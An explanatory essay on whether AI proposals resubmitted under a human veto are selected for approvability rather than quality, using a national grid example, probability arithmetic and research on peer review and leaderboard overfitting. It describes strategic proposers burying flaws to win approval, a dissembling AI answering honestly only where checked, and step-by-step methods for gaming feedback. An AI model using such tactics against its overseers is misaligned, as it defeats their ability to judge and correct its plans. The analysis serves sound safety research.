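# Repeated AI proposals under a human veto: does resubmission select for approval rather than quality?

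## What is the argument about repeated proposals under a veto?

Under a human veto, an AI system proposes plans and people accept or reject each one. People cannot rewrite a plan, but if they reject it, the system may submit another. Writers on AI safety have discussed versions of this arrangement since at least 2004, mostly with superintelligence in mind, meaning AI that far outperforms humans in nearly every field. The arrangement is attractive because nothing large happens unless a human has agreed to it. But if the system may keep submitting plans until one passes, the whole procedure amounts to a search for a plan that humans will approve, and that plan need not be a good one.

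### The procedure

Suppose a country's electricity grid is old and failing. An AI system drafts a plan to rebuild it, covering the routes of the lines, the power stations to close, the storage to build and the order of the works. A panel of nine people reads the plan and accepts or rejects it as a whole. Construction begins if the panel accepts. Otherwise, the system revises the plan or drafts a new one, and the panel votes again. This continues until the panel accepts a plan or somebody stops the process. If the panel never accepts one, the country keeps its existing grid, which is the status quo.

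The AI system is the *proposer* and the panel is the *vetoer*, the person or group who can accept or reject a plan but cannot amend it. A *resubmission* is any new or revised plan that follows a rejection. The argument depends on the difference between a plan's quality and its approvability. A plan's *quality* is how good it would be by the standard the panel is trying to apply, judged with full knowledge of its effects. Its *approvability* is how likely this particular panel is to accept it, as presented. Suppose a grid plan saves money by ordering every large transformer from one foreign factory, with a two-year wait for replacements, and mentions this on page 900. Such a plan could have high approvability but low quality. If the panel accepts it, but would have rejected it had the members understood what a fire at that factory would do, the result is a *false approval*. Since the standard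 is the panel's own, a plan is not low in quality merely because an outside critic dislikes it.

Similar loops are already in use, with AI reviewers in place of humans. *Advancing Model Research in AgentX* (2026) describes one for recommender systems, the software that chooses what a website shows each user. One component writes a research proposal and an independent auditor reviews it. The first component then fixes the most important fault and resubmits, until the auditor approves or the process reaches a limit on time or revisions. In one case, the review caught a draft aimed at a different prediction task from the problem it was supposed to fix. Rejection worked as the designers intended here, but the auditor had an advantage over the grid panel because it could explain what was wrong.

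### Why people want a veto

People who instruct a very powerful system may word the instruction badly, or the system may misread it, and they may not get a second chance. In *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2014) discussed a kind of AI he called a genie, which carries out a high-level command and then waits for the next. He suggested that one could build a "genie-with-a-preview", which would predict the salient results of a command and ask for confirmation before acting. The human still gives the command, but she makes the decision that counts afterwards, when she sees the predicted results and can call it off.

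Later in the book, Bostrom considered whether humans should review a superintelligence's plans before they take effect. A preview could expose a mistake in the system's design. If it showed a ruined future, the builders could scrap the code and try something else. But he also saw a risk that people who could send back every draft they disliked would end up with a future shaped by their present preconceptions. On balance, he thought it prudent to use a preview if one were available, with a simple veto that the reviewer could use only a few times.

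Other designs keep the human decision but change the process around it. *Task-directed AGI*, an article on the AI alignment website Arbital, argues for systems that carry out limited tasks, partly because such a system can question its user before and during the work. That helps only if the system recognises which situations are ambiguous. Eric Drexler's *The Open Agency Model* divides the work among many AI systems. Some generate diverse proposals, others criticise them, and others carry out bounded tasks that leave room for oversight. Both designs assume that judging a plan is easier than making one, so that nine people who could never design a national grid might still recognise a bad design.

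### The Last Judge and the dozen tries

The idea of a judge who can only answer yes or no goes back to *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004). Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) is a proposed goal for a superintelligence, which would do what humanity would agree in wanting if people knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished they were. Yudkowsky asked what would happen if the programmers built this as designed and it still harmed people. As a safeguard, they might appoint a "Last Judge", chosen for tolerance and broad-mindedness, to look at the predicted outcome and return one bit, 1 or 0.

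He kept the answer so short because programmers who could adjust the outcome to their liking would in effect be taking over the world, whereas programmers who could only stop it would leave humanity no worse off than before. "Steering wheels are forbidden; off switches are not," he wrote. He did not commit to having a Last Judge, and left the question of whether the system would need one to a future theory of safe AI.

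Yudkowsky's main doubt was about wrongful rejection. He thought any future, however good, would contain something to horrify people alive today, much as the America of 2000 would have horrified most Americans of 1800. He supposed that if he wrote down ten dilemmas a Last Judge might face, he would not answer all ten correctly. A wrongful rejection leaves things as they were, but it also sends the builders back for another attempt, and each attempt gives the judge another chance to approve something she should not. He advised builders to allow themselves about three attempts.

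He gave the reason for such caution most sharply in a note to a later page, Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*. He wrote that a project should not take a dozen tries at defining CEV, because needing so many would indicate something extremely wrong with the method that produced the answers. If one of them did eventually pass, he argued, the most likely reason would be that nobody could see its remaining flaws, not that the researchers had removed them all.

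For example, suppose the first draft of the grid plan has ten serious flaws, and the panel can notice six of them. Each time the panel votes no, the proposer finds and fixes one of the six. After six rejections, the panel sees nothing wrong and votes yes. Four flaws remain because the panel cannot see them and so never rejected the plan over them. The plan is still much better than the first draft. If the proposer instead discards each rejected plan and writes a new one, the plan that passes has no visible flaws but as many hidden ones as a new draft usually has. In both cases, the panel's approval does not show how many hidden flaws are left.

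Yudkowsky's note is about human researchers who keep revising a definition. The argument about AI proposals extends his point to an AI system that keeps submitting plans. The system may be far more capable than the people who judge its plans, and it may be drafting them to win those people's approval.

### The argument, premise by premise

1. The vetoer's verdicts track quality imperfectly. Some bad plans would pass and some good ones would fail.
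2. A rejection leads to another attempt, so the procedure tends to run until something passes.
3. The verdict therefore selects the plan that takes effect. Quality counts only so far as it changes the verdict.
4. A capable proposer may find it easier to produce a plan that passes than a plan that is good.
5. So a yes that comes at the end of a run of rejections is weaker evidence of quality than it looks to someone who sees only the last vote.

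Nine readers of a thousand-page grid plan will sometimes misjudge it, and a superintelligence's proposals would be harder to judge. *Superintelligence 15*, a set of reading-group notes on Bostrom's chapter, points out that the future is so large that any preview of it must be a short summary. The human will notice a fatal detail only if the AI draws attention to it, and an AI that doesn't know where it is wrong about what people value can't tell which details to show. People can also reject sound proposals. *Propose to Learn, Learn to Propose* (2026) models an AI assistant whose user can only accept or reject each suggestion, and treats a rejection as possible evidence about what the user is able to evaluate.

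The argument does not apply to tasks where verdicts are almost never wrong. Bostrom gives the example of mathematical proof. Finding a proof may take more insight than any human has, but a simple mechanical procedure can check it. A correct proof found on the thousandth attempt is therefore as good as one found on the first. No such procedure exists for checking the grid plan, or most of the plans people would want a superintelligence to make.

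The set-up assumes that a rejection leads to another attempt. A country could decide to keep its old grid after one rejection, but in practice the need that prompted the first plan remains, and it puts pressure on both the judge and the drafter. *The proposal to add a "Last Judge" to an AI* describes a hypothetical sensible design team whose judge keeps rejecting the launch. The team fears that a rival will launch something worse. It concludes, reasonably but wrongly, that the judge must be malfunctioning, and launches with the judge disabled.

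If verdicts are imperfect and proposals are resubmitted until one passes, the process almost automatically selects for approval. The harm depends on how closely approval follows quality, and if the panel judges well, selecting for approval is nearly the same as selecting for quality. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) reports a small measurement of the gap in a different setting. An AI agent proposed rewrites of its own workings, and each rewrite received a public score, which the agent could see, and a private grade, which determined whether the rewrite passed. About a quarter of the graded rewrites that failed had beaten the existing version on the public score, so they would have passed if that score had been the veto. Chance may explain some of these cases, since grade differences of 0.004 to 0.007 were small compared with the variation between runs. Still, this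 is the pattern Goodhart's law describes, in which a measure used as a target tends to stop tracking what it measured.

The argument depends most on its fourth premise, which is also the hardest to settle. In the premise's favour, whether a plan passes depends on what nine people notice in the weeks they have, while whether it is good depends on how a whole grid behaves over decades of storms and equipment failures. Probably many more plans look sound to nine readers than are sound. Against the premise, designing a good plan is often the most reliable way to produce one that looks good, and a system able enough to fool the panel about transformers may also be able to design an excellent grid without much trouble. Which of these happens depends not just on the proposer's ability but largely on what it is looking for and how it responds to rejection.

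### Blind, learning and strategic proposers

A *blind* proposer is one whose next plan does not depend on earlier verdicts. An example is a system that draws grid plans at random from a large fixed stock and submits them to the panel one after another. It cannot exploit the panel because it never takes in the panel's answers. Harm can come only by chance, since the panel sometimes errs and more submissions give it more opportunities to do so. It is not obvious whether the eventual approval is less reliable in this case, because the thirteenth plan was drawn the same way as the first.

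A *learning* proposer uses earlier verdicts to choose its next plan. *Collaborative AI agents for autonomous experimental research with solid-state quantum spins* (2026) reports an example in which one AI agent acted as head of a laboratory and judged other agents' research proposals for novelty, validity, significance and feasibility. Over about 30 hours it rejected 75 proposals and accepted none in the first 17 batches. A manager agent then found that a few recurring ideas accounted for 52 of 56 fresh proposals, and excluded those ideas from the proposers' instructions. The next nine proposals explored seven new directions. Eventually the head of the laboratory picked out an idea it had rejected, explained what was wrong with it, and accepted a revised version.

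This could be a demanding reviewer drawing better work out of its staff, or a staff that learned over 75 failures what this reviewer would let through. The sequence of verdicts looks the same either way. The reviewer's written criticism favours the first reading, since criticism can identify a real fault, while a bare veto gives the proposer much less to go on. Arbital describes a one-bit judge who reveals even less. The volunteer who inspects the outcome might sit in a room rigged with explosives that go off if the answer is 0, so that the programmers learn only that the result was rejected. This was meant to keep them from overriding a result they disliked, but it would also leave a learning proposer with very little to learn from.

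A *strategic* proposer chooses and presents its plans to win acceptance. It puts the transformer contract on page 900 because few panel members read that far. Bostrom saw a similar danger in spot checks on a question-answering AI, because a dissembling system might answer correctly only where it believed that humans could verify the answer. In one version of CEV on the same Arbital page, Yudkowsky tried to exclude such behaviour by stipulation. The AI first works out what everyone on Earth would want, and then a vote based on the extrapolated wishes of the project's contributors accepts or rejects the result. Before the vote, the process removes from the extrapolated people any concern about being checked, so that the check cannot influence the result.

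The argument is strongest against a strategic proposer, although repetition may matter least in that case. A system that could predict the nine members' votes well enough would get a bad plan approved on the first vote. Rejections make such a system more dangerous only to the extent that they help correct errors in its predictions.

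## Does repetition let bad plans through if the proposer learns nothing?

The argument that resubmission selects for approval rather than quality is hardest to make when the proposer learns nothing from rejections, because repetition can then do harm only by chance. If the panel knows how good the proposer's plans usually are and every submission is a new plan, a short calculation suggests that repetition does not make the panel's approval any less reliable. If either assumption fails, approval after many rejections can be much weaker evidence that a plan is good than approval at the start.

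### The first yes and the fiftieth

Take the system that draws its grid plans at random from a large stock, and suppose that a share *b* of them are good. The panel accepts a good plan with probability *t* and a bad plan with probability *f*. On any one submission, the chance that the plan is good and the panel accepts it is *bt*. The chance that the plan is bad and the panel accepts it is (1 − *b*)*f*. The fraction of accepted plans that are good is therefore

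P(good | accepted) = *bt* / (*bt* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

If one plan in five is good, and the panel accepts 90% of good plans and 5% of bad ones, then about 82% of accepted plans are good (0.18/0.22).

Suppose the panel rejects forty-nine plans and accepts the fiftieth. That plan came from the same pool as the first, and the same people judged it in the same way. The formula doesn't depend on the earlier rejections, so the chance that the plan is good is still 0.82. For this proposer, a yes after many rejections is just as strong evidence that a plan is good as an immediate yes.

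The same quantity appears in research on AI systems that generate many answers to a question and keep one that a checker accepts. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) derives an exact formula for the chance of getting a correct answer after *N* attempts, (*a*/*s*)(1 − (1 − *s*)^*N*), where *s* is the chance that the checker accepts a given answer and *a* is the chance that the answer is both correct and accepted. For the grid, *s* is 0.22 and *a* is 0.18. The chance of getting a good plan is 18% with one attempt and 75% with ten, and it never exceeds 82%, however many attempts are made.

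That ceiling can be much lower. If only one plan in fifty were good, only 27% of the plans the same panel approved would be good. Wrongful rejections also lower the ceiling. If a panel accepted only 45% of good plans, 69% of its approvals would be right, because it would see more bad plans for each good one it let through. These figures illustrate Yudkowsky's worry about a judge who turns down good futures. In all these cases, though, an approval is equally likely to be wrong whether it comes early or late in the series of proposals.

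### More approvals of both kinds

Repetition makes the panel more likely to approve a plan. With a single attempt, the country gets a good plan 18% of the time and a bad one 4% of the time, and otherwise keeps its old grid. If the system may keep proposing until the panel approves a plan, the country gets a good plan 82% of the time and a bad one 18% of the time. Good and bad approvals both more than quadruple, growing in the same proportion.

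As long as the odds are known and fixed, repetition doesn't change whether submitting a plan is worthwhile. If the harm from a bad plan is less than 4.5 times the benefit of a good one, the first attempt is worth making and so is every later one. If the harm is greater than that, even the first plan should not have gone to the panel.

The result is much worse if the stock contains no good plans at all, for example because every plan came from a computer model that leaves out winter storms. The chance that the panel approves one of them within *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*. With *f* at 5%, this is 40% for ten attempts, 64% for twenty and 92% for fifty. The panel is more likely than not to approve a bad plan within fourteen attempts, even though it rejects nineteen out of twenty on average.

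These figures also assume that the panel judges the fiftieth plan as carefully as the first, which seems optimistic. *Science Utopia?* (2026) reports a simulation of a research community, run with and without the resubmission of rejected papers. With resubmission, each active reviewer had about 5.7 reviews to write in the tenth year, compared with 1.9 without it, partly because fewer reviewers remained active. If a similar load made the grid panel careless enough to accept 10% of bad plans instead of 5%, then 69% of the plans it approved would be good, down from 82%.

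### A run of rejections as evidence

In practice, the panel will not know what is in the proposer's stock of plans. Suppose there is a 90% chance that it faces the ordinary proposer described above, and a 10% chance that it faces one with only bad plans. The panel can judge which is more likely by counting rejections, since it rejects 78% of the ordinary proposer's plans and 95% of the other's. Each rejection multiplies the odds that all the plans are bad by 0.95/0.78, or about 1.22. Those odds start at 1 to 9, and rise to about 4 to 5 after ten straight rejections and almost 6 to 1 after twenty.

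| Rejections so far | Chance that the proposer has only bad plans | Chance that a plan accepted next is good |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 80% |
| 5 | 23% | 77% |
| 10 | 44% | 69% |
| 20 | 85% | 36% |

As rejections accumulate, an eventual approval becomes less reliable, slowly at first and then steeply. After seventeen rejections, an approval is more likely to be wrong than right. This happens even if the proposer learns nothing and the panel stays just as careful. The rejections make it likely that the plans come from a bad source, and a plan from a bad source is probably bad even if the panel approves it.

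This also changes how to interpret a yes on the fiftieth plan. The ordinary proposer would get forty-nine rejections in a row only about five times in a million, so a proposer with such a run is almost certainly not the ordinary one. With the 10% doubt above, the approved fiftieth plan has about a 0.2% chance of being good. The earlier result is correct when the proposer's stock is known, but a very long run of rejections is strong evidence that the stock was misjudged. Yudkowsky's warning about needing a dozen tries follows the same logic. After twelve rejections in this example, the proposer is slightly more likely than not to have nothing good to offer.

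Runs this long are uncommon. The panel would reach ten rejections about 13% of the time and twenty about 4%. But most of the hopeless proposer's approvals come in these long runs. It gets a plan through 5% of the time with one attempt and always succeeds with unlimited attempts. Across both kinds of proposer, the chance of a false approval rises from 4% with a single attempt to 26% if the process continues until the panel says yes.

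Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) measured this effect in programming in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*. They had AI models write many programs for each of a set of problems, used a short set of automatic tests to accept or reject them, and then ran the accepted programs through a longer set of hidden tests. False approvals became more common as the number of attempts grew, even though each attempt was independent of the one before. The models solved the easy problems within a few attempts, so the remaining problems were mostly hard ones, on which wrong programs were more likely.

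Stroebl and colleagues also built a simple model. With the values they measured for Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model, it implies that a program accepted on the first attempt is correct about 84% of the time, compared with 58% after one rejection and 42% after two. The fall is much faster than in the grid example because easy and hard problems differ so much. The uncertainty in this model is about the problem rather than the proposer. The panel could face the same uncertainty, since ten rejected plans might mean that good grids are very hard to design within the budget.

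A run of rejections can be a reason to trust the plan that finally passes. Suppose a minister knows the proposer well but does not know how strict the panel is. A strict panel might accept only 30% of good plans and 0.5% of bad ones. If one plan in five is good, 94% of the plans such a panel accepted would be good. Many rejections would make the minister more confident that the panel is strict, and so more confident in the plan it eventually accepts. The effect of the rejections depends on whether poor plans or a strict panel better explains them.

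### Submitting the same plan again

So far each submission has been a new plan. A blind proposer could instead resubmit one plan unchanged, over and over. Whether that works depends on why the panel makes mistakes. Some errors are *random*, so the same plan might pass on another day, with different readers or more time. Others are *systematic*, such as a flaw that the panel never sees. A panel that accepts 5% of bad plans could be making either kind of error. Each bad plan might have a 5% chance of passing on any given day, or one bad plan in twenty might have an invisible flaw and pass every time. If every submission is new, both cases give the same results.

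They differ sharply once the proposer resubmits the same plan. Suppose the errors are entirely random. A plan that passes on its first attempt is good with probability 0.82. The probability falls to 0.32 if the plan passes after one rejection. After two rejections it is 0.05, because the panel would reject a good plan twice only 1% of the time and a bad one about 90% of the time. If the proposer may resubmit forever, every plan passes eventually, so an accepted plan is good with probability 0.20, the same as a plan picked from the stock without a panel.

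Even one appeal can let more bad plans through. *Hidden Actions and Hidden Information in Peer Review* (2025) models a journal that lets authors challenge a rejection for a fee, then evaluates the paper afresh and ignores the first result. The paper describes this as a simplification that may be inefficient. If the grid panel also evaluated appeals afresh and every rejected proposer appealed once, the chance that an accepted plan is good would fall from 82% to 72%. A fee could reduce this drop if proposers with good plans were more willing to pay it than those with bad plans.

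The best evidence of how random real verdicts are comes from NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference that has twice sent a sample of its papers to two independent committees. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023) reported in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* that in 2021 the committees disagreed on 203 of 882 papers, or 23%. If they had accepted the same share of papers at random, they would have disagreed on about 35%. Roughly half the papers accepted by one committee were rejected by the other. A paper that one committee rejected had a 14.9% chance of acceptance by the other.

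The first experiment, in 2014, gave similar results. Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, reported disagreement on 43 of 166 papers. After adjusting for generous and harsh reviewers, they estimated that about half the variation in scores came from opinions that a paper's other reviewers did not share. Huang (2026), in *The Review Lottery*, used public review scores to estimate how much a second committee would disagree with the first at ICLR, another machine-learning conference. The estimates for 2017 to 2025 were between 20% and 25%, with no robust trend, although the method somewhat understated disagreement when Huang checked it against the 2021 experiment.

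If every rejected paper had a 14.9% chance at each new attempt, more than half would get in within five attempts. The true figure is probably lower, since papers that fail repeatedly are likely to be weaker than papers that fail once. Still, persistence clearly helps to some extent. Cortes and Lawrence traced 680 of the 1,264 papers that NeurIPS rejected in 2014 and found that 427 had appeared in other venues, many of them prestigious. Luck does not explain all of these successes, because some authors will have improved their papers in the meantime.

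Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2023) modelled such persistence in *A System-Level Analysis of Conference Peer Review*. In the simplest version of their model, authors know how good their papers are, reviewers see quality plus random noise, and the conference treats every resubmission as new. Authors can also publish immediately in a venue that accepts everything. These authors learn nothing from rejection, so anyone who finds it worthwhile to submit once will keep submitting until the conference accepts. All submitted papers therefore get in eventually, even if the conference rejects most submissions in any one round. Zhang and colleagues call this the resubmission paradox.

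Reviewing still matters in this model, but only because it deters authors with weak papers, who expect a long wait and take the easy option instead. An author submits if the chance of acceptance in each round exceeds (1 − *η*)/(*V* − *η*), where *V* is the value of acceptance compared with the easy option and *η* is the fraction of that value left after a round's delay. With *V* at 5 and *η* at 0.7, authors submit any paper with more than a 7% chance per round. For a very patient author, with *η* at 0.99, a 0.25% chance is enough.

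The conference can compensate by setting its bar above the quality it wants. If each paper has one reviewer and the noise follows a bell curve, the bar has to be about 1.5 standard deviations of the noise above that quality for the first kind of author, and 2.8 for the patient one. The higher bar also means that good papers have to go through many rounds before they pass. An AI system that can submit plans with almost no effort is closer to the patient author, or worse, because it may not be deterred at all. A blind proposer also has no information about which of its plans are good.

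When Zhang and colleagues simulated authors who were unsure of their own papers, the papers still in circulation after several rejections tended to be good, because their authors had strong initial reasons for confidence and had not given up. Repeated rejections can be a good sign for a plan only if resubmitting is a burden to the proposer and it would have stopped if it had doubted the plan.

Human reviewers respond to a record of rejections. In a randomised trial, *Prior and Prejudice* (2020) had 133 novice reviewers assess 19 papers and told some of them that a similar venue had already rejected the paper. Those reviewers gave scores 0.78 points lower on a ten-point scale. The study calls this a bias, but a somewhat lower score is justified if the paper has not changed and the earlier reviewers were competent. Reviewers may, however, mark a paper down even when those conditions don't hold.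 In a survey, *ML Researchers Support Openness in Peer Review* (2025) found authors who had substantially rewritten a rejected paper and still received word-for-word copies of the old reviews.

### Flaws that every panel misses

Two-committee experiments can only detect disagreement, so if both committees miss the same flaw, their decision looks sound and consistent. In 2021, NeurIPS rejected four papers that one committee had accepted, because it considered them fatally flawed. Nobody knows how many papers had a flaw that neither committee found. Cortes and Lawrence point out that two committees that chose papers by their number of references would agree perfectly but still choose badly.

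Researchers have tested reviewers more directly by planting errors in papers. *Keep calm and carry on*, an article about academic publishing, describes a study in which researchers put nine major errors into each of three papers and sent the papers to reviewers for the *BMJ*, a medical journal. On average the reviewers found about three errors or fewer. *The Peer Review Process* describes a 1998 study with eight planted errors in which no reviewer found more than five.

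Reviewers evidently miss a lot, but these totals do not show whether they all miss the same things. If each of the nine members of the grid panel independently caught about 30% of a plan's flaws, together they would miss only about 4%. If they all had the same training and the same blind spots, nine members would catch hardly any more flaws than one member would.

AI judges seem to share blind spots. Iyengar found that a third of the wrong answers to a set of mathematics problems were accepted by at least six of eight language models acting as judges. Adding more judges helps little in such cases and can make matters worse, because a majority vote makes the verdict that most judges tend to give even more likely. A yes becomes less reliable if voting increases the acceptance of wrong answers by a larger factor than the acceptance of right ones. Iyengar found this effect on the mathematics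 problems but not on a set of difficult science questions.

Agreement among AI judges is therefore hard to interpret. *APRES* (2026) reports that review committees of language models disagreed less often than the human committees at NeurIPS, especially when the models came from the same family. The models may have less random error or may be making the same mistakes, and comparing their verdicts with each other can't show which.

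Suppose a grid plan now has to pass two panels. If their errors are random and independent, the chance that an accepted plan is good rises from 82% to 99%. If the second panel has the same blind spots as the first, the chance stays at 82%. Systematic error does give some protection against a proposer that resubmits the same bad plan, since a panel that can see the flaw will see it every time. But a proposer that keeps bringing new plans will sooner or later bring one that has only flaws the panel cannot see. A proposer that learns nothing has to wait for such a plan to turn up by chance, whereas one that learns from rejections may find it sooner.

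## What does a proposer learn from each rejection?

How quickly a learning proposer finds a plan that passes depends on the feedback it gets with each rejection. It learns very little from a bare no and much more from scores, vote counts and reasons. Research on machine-learning competitions shows how a proposer can use such feedback to win approval without improving its plans.

### What a bare rejection conveys

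The answer to a yes-or-no question conveys one bit of information if both answers were equally likely, and less if it was the more likely answer. The grid panel in the earlier examples rejects 78% of the plans it sees, so a rejection conveys log₂(1/0.78), or about 0.36 bits. If the panel also named its objection from a list of sixteen equally likely ones, the objection alone would give the proposer four bits, about as much as eleven bare rejections.

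The procedure also ends at the first yes, so the proposer chooses another plan only if the panel has rejected every earlier one. It could therefore write its whole list of plans, in order, before the first vote. Its skill lies entirely in how it orders the list, because it chooses each plan on the assumption that the panel has rejected all those above it.

A proposer can still learn a lot from a well-ordered list. Suppose the panel has a secret cost limit and the proposer wants to build as much as possible. It offers a grid for $40 billion, then a slightly smaller one for $39 billion, and so on. If the panel first accepts at $33 billion, its limit is between $33 billion and $34 billion, and the country pays nearly the most the panel would accept.

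Or perhaps the panel objects to just one of a plan's sixteen main features, and the proposer wants to keep the other fifteen. If it alters one feature at a time, it may collect fifteen more rejections before the panel accepts. It does better to alter eight at once. If the panel still says no, the objection must be to one of the other eight, so the proposer restores the first eight and alters four of the rest. If it keeps halving the remaining candidates, it collects at most four more rejections instead of fifteen, though it may win approval earlier with a plan that gives up more than necessary.

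A proposer often learns more than a yes or no. If the panel publishes how many of its nine members voted in favour, there are ten possible results instead of two, and the proposer can tell whether a failed revision won more votes than the version before it. If the same panel also judges the proposer's plans for railways and reservoirs, the proposer learns from acceptances as well, and over dozens of projects it could form a fairly detailed picture of what these nine people approve.

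### The nearest plan that passes

Knowing which plans the panel will accept doesn't settle which of them the proposer will choose. If the panel rejects a $40 billion grid because it costs too much, the proposer could drop some of the battery sites and bring the cost down to $34 billion. It could also keep every site but lease the batteries for thirty years. This would cut the construction budget to $34 billion but raise the total cost to $45 billion, with the lease payments listed in an appendix. If the members judge cost by the construction budget, both revisions pass. The panel's verdicts then give the proposer no reason to prefer the cheaper grid, and the leased version keeps more of the original plan.

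Yudkowsky described this pattern in Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy*. When programmers add a penalty to rule out the action an AI system rates best, the next-best action may be a very similar one that just escapes the penalty. In his example, an AI that aims to make people happy plans to give them heroin. When the programmers penalise that, it turns to cocaine, and then to researching a new drug that isn't on any list. When they penalise forcing any psychoactive drug on people, the AI plans to build a separate machine to do it, then to pay humans to do it, and then to run an advertising campaign so that people take heroin voluntarily.

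Yudkowsky expects this to happen under three conditions. The system must search for whatever best serves its criterion, the range of possible actions must be too rich for people to describe all the bad ones, and people must be unable to specify exactly what they value. Noughts and crosses doesn't meet the second condition, because if the rules ban the centre square, anyone can check that no other square is nearly equivalent to it.

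A national grid easily meets the second and third conditions. The first condition and the harm both depend on the proposer. If the proposer ranks plans by how reliably they would supply power at an acceptable cost, the nearest plan to a rejected one is probably also quite good. A proposer that ranks them by how much gets built will cut as little construction as possible in each revision.

A veto is stronger than a penalty in one respect, because the panel reads every new plan and can reject those that a penalty's wording would miss. It can reject the lease as readily as the purchase, provided it notices that the two have much the same effect. A commenter on the Arbital article objected that sensible people would never build a system to maximise a goal minus a list of exceptions, because the design looks doomed for many other reasons too. That may well be true of how people will write goals,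 but a veto with resubmission builds up a similar list, one rejection at a time.

### High scores from random guesses

The best-developed theory of learning from verdicts concerns machine-learning competitions. The organiser keeps secret the correct answers to a set of test items, such as photographs to classify. Contestants submit their answers repeatedly, and a public leaderboard shows how many each submission got right. The organiser wants the score to estimate how well a contestant's method would do on new items. The score of a first submission is a fair estimate, but later scores may not be, once contestants use earlier scores to decide what to submit next.

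Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, showed how badly this can go. Their contestant knows nothing about the subject and never looks at the items. Each of the *n* items has a yes-or-no answer, and the contestant proceeds as follows:

1. Submit *k* lists of random guesses.
2. Keep the lists that score 50% or better.
3. For each item, take the majority answer among those lists, and submit the result.

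A list of random guesses typically scores about 1/(2√*n*) above or below 50%, which is 0.8 percentage points for 4,000 items. A list that scores above 50% does so by luck, but it still matches slightly more than half of the hidden answers, so each guess on it is a very weak hint. The majority vote adds these hints together. As the contestant adds lists, the combined hint grows in proportion to *k*, while the random scatter grows only in proportion to √*k*. The final score therefore beats 50% by an amount of order √(*k*/*n*). For 4,000 items and 1,000 submissions, the score is about 61%.

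The contestant would still score 50% on new items. Blum and Hardt ran the demonstration with 12,000 items and used 4,000 of them for the leaderboard. The final submission scored well above chance on those 4,000 but no better than random guessing on the other 8,000. A contestant could do this without intending to cheat, since people doing honest work also try many things, keep what scores well and combine the results.

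A grid proposer could do something similar if the panel published its vote counts. It could vary hundreds of details at random, keep the versions that gained a vote, and merge them. The merged plan would appeal to these nine members even if none of the details mattered to the grid. Rejections without vote counts would not be enough, because a plan that nearly passed would get the same answer as one that nobody liked.

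### Reporting only clear improvements

Kaggle, the largest competition platform, deals with this problem mainly by limiting how often contestants may submit. Blum and Hardt proposed limiting what the leaderboard reveals. Their mechanism, the Ladder, publishes a new score only if a submission beats the previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the previous best. The random guesser then has very little to combine. Among a thousand lists of random guesses, only about seven will beat every earlier list, and fewer will do so by the required margin.

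The proof that this works is a counting argument. If the best score can change only in steps of at least *η*, it can change at most about 1/*η* times, so a contestant can receive only a fairly small number of different sequences of feedback. This limits the number of submissions that the feedback could lead to, and a test set of moderate size can be accurate on all of them at once. For *k* submissions and *n* test examples, the error in the best score is then at most of order (log(*kn*)/*n*)^(1/3). This bound depends on the logarithm of *k*, whereas the error of an ordinary leaderboard can grow with the square root of *k*.

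*Climbing a shaky ladder* (Hardt, 2017) later improved the error bound's dependence on test size from roughly *n*^(−1/3) to *n*^(−0.4) by adding random noise to the comparisons and published scores. The protection seems to do contestants little harm. When Blum and Hardt applied the Ladder to 1,785 submissions from a Kaggle competition, the rankings barely changed.

The same counting shows why a bare veto is hard to exploit. Before each attempt, the only feedback the proposer can have received is a run of rejections, so its ten attempts amount to a list of ten plans. The panel's random errors are no more likely to let a bad plan through than if the proposer had chosen all ten in advance. Its advantage over a blind proposer comes from choosing a better list.

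### Several ways to be best

The Ladder gives each submission a single score, but people usually care about several things. Allouah and Duchi (2026), in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, studied benchmarks (standard tests for comparing AI models) that measure several criteria and let users weight them. A submission that sets no overall record may still be the best so far for a user who cares mostly about one criterion. With many possible weightings, many more submissions can set some record, and each record reveals a little about the hidden answers.

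Allouah and Duchi worked out how large a test set must be, in the worst case, to keep reporting the best scores accurately over *k* submissions. For any fixed number of criteria, the size needs to grow only like log *k*. Once the number of criteria reaches some constant multiple of log *k*, the size must grow like √*k*, the same rate as if the test had to score every submission accurately. Going from a thousand submissions to a million doubles log *k* but multiplies √*k* by more than thirty. The √*k* rate applies even if the benchmark reports only the approximate winner under each weighting, without any scores.

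They also attacked snapshots of four language-model benchmarks with between five and ten criteria. Each submission was a randomly generated router, a rule that sends each question to one of two language models. The attacker then combined the successful routers by majority vote, much as in Blum and Hardt's demonstration. In one version, the attacker saw a router's overall score only if it set a new record. In the other, it saw the router's score on every criterion, unless an earlier submission had been at least as good on all of them and better on at least one.

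| Average over four benchmarks | Overall records only | Scores on every criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between scores on reused and held-out questions (nine trials in ten had a smaller gap) | 4.14 points | 8.36 points |
| Trials with a false winner, a router that came first on the reused questions but not on the held-out ones | 48.5% | 95.2% |

On the HELM Lite benchmark, the false-winner rate rose from under 1% to over 99%. No final router came first on the held-out questions in any trial. Reporting only clear improvements helped less when the feedback was richer. On the HELM Capabilities benchmark, with a margin of half a percentage point, the false-winner rate was still 66.8%, compared with 8.4% when the attacker saw only overall records. Larger margins reduced the rate further but began to hide real improvements.

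A grid panel also judges by many criteria, including cost, reliability, land use and speed of construction. If it responds to each rejected plan by naming the criteria on which that plan beat all the earlier ones, it gives the richer kind of feedback. But the attacks used 2,048 submissions on one benchmark and 32,768 on each of the others, far more than nine people could read.

### Years of reuse with little harm

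These attacks show what a determined contestant could do, but ordinary researchers have reused the same tests for years with much less damage. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two collections of labelled photographs that researchers had relied on for almost a decade. Every model did worse on the new photographs, by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet.

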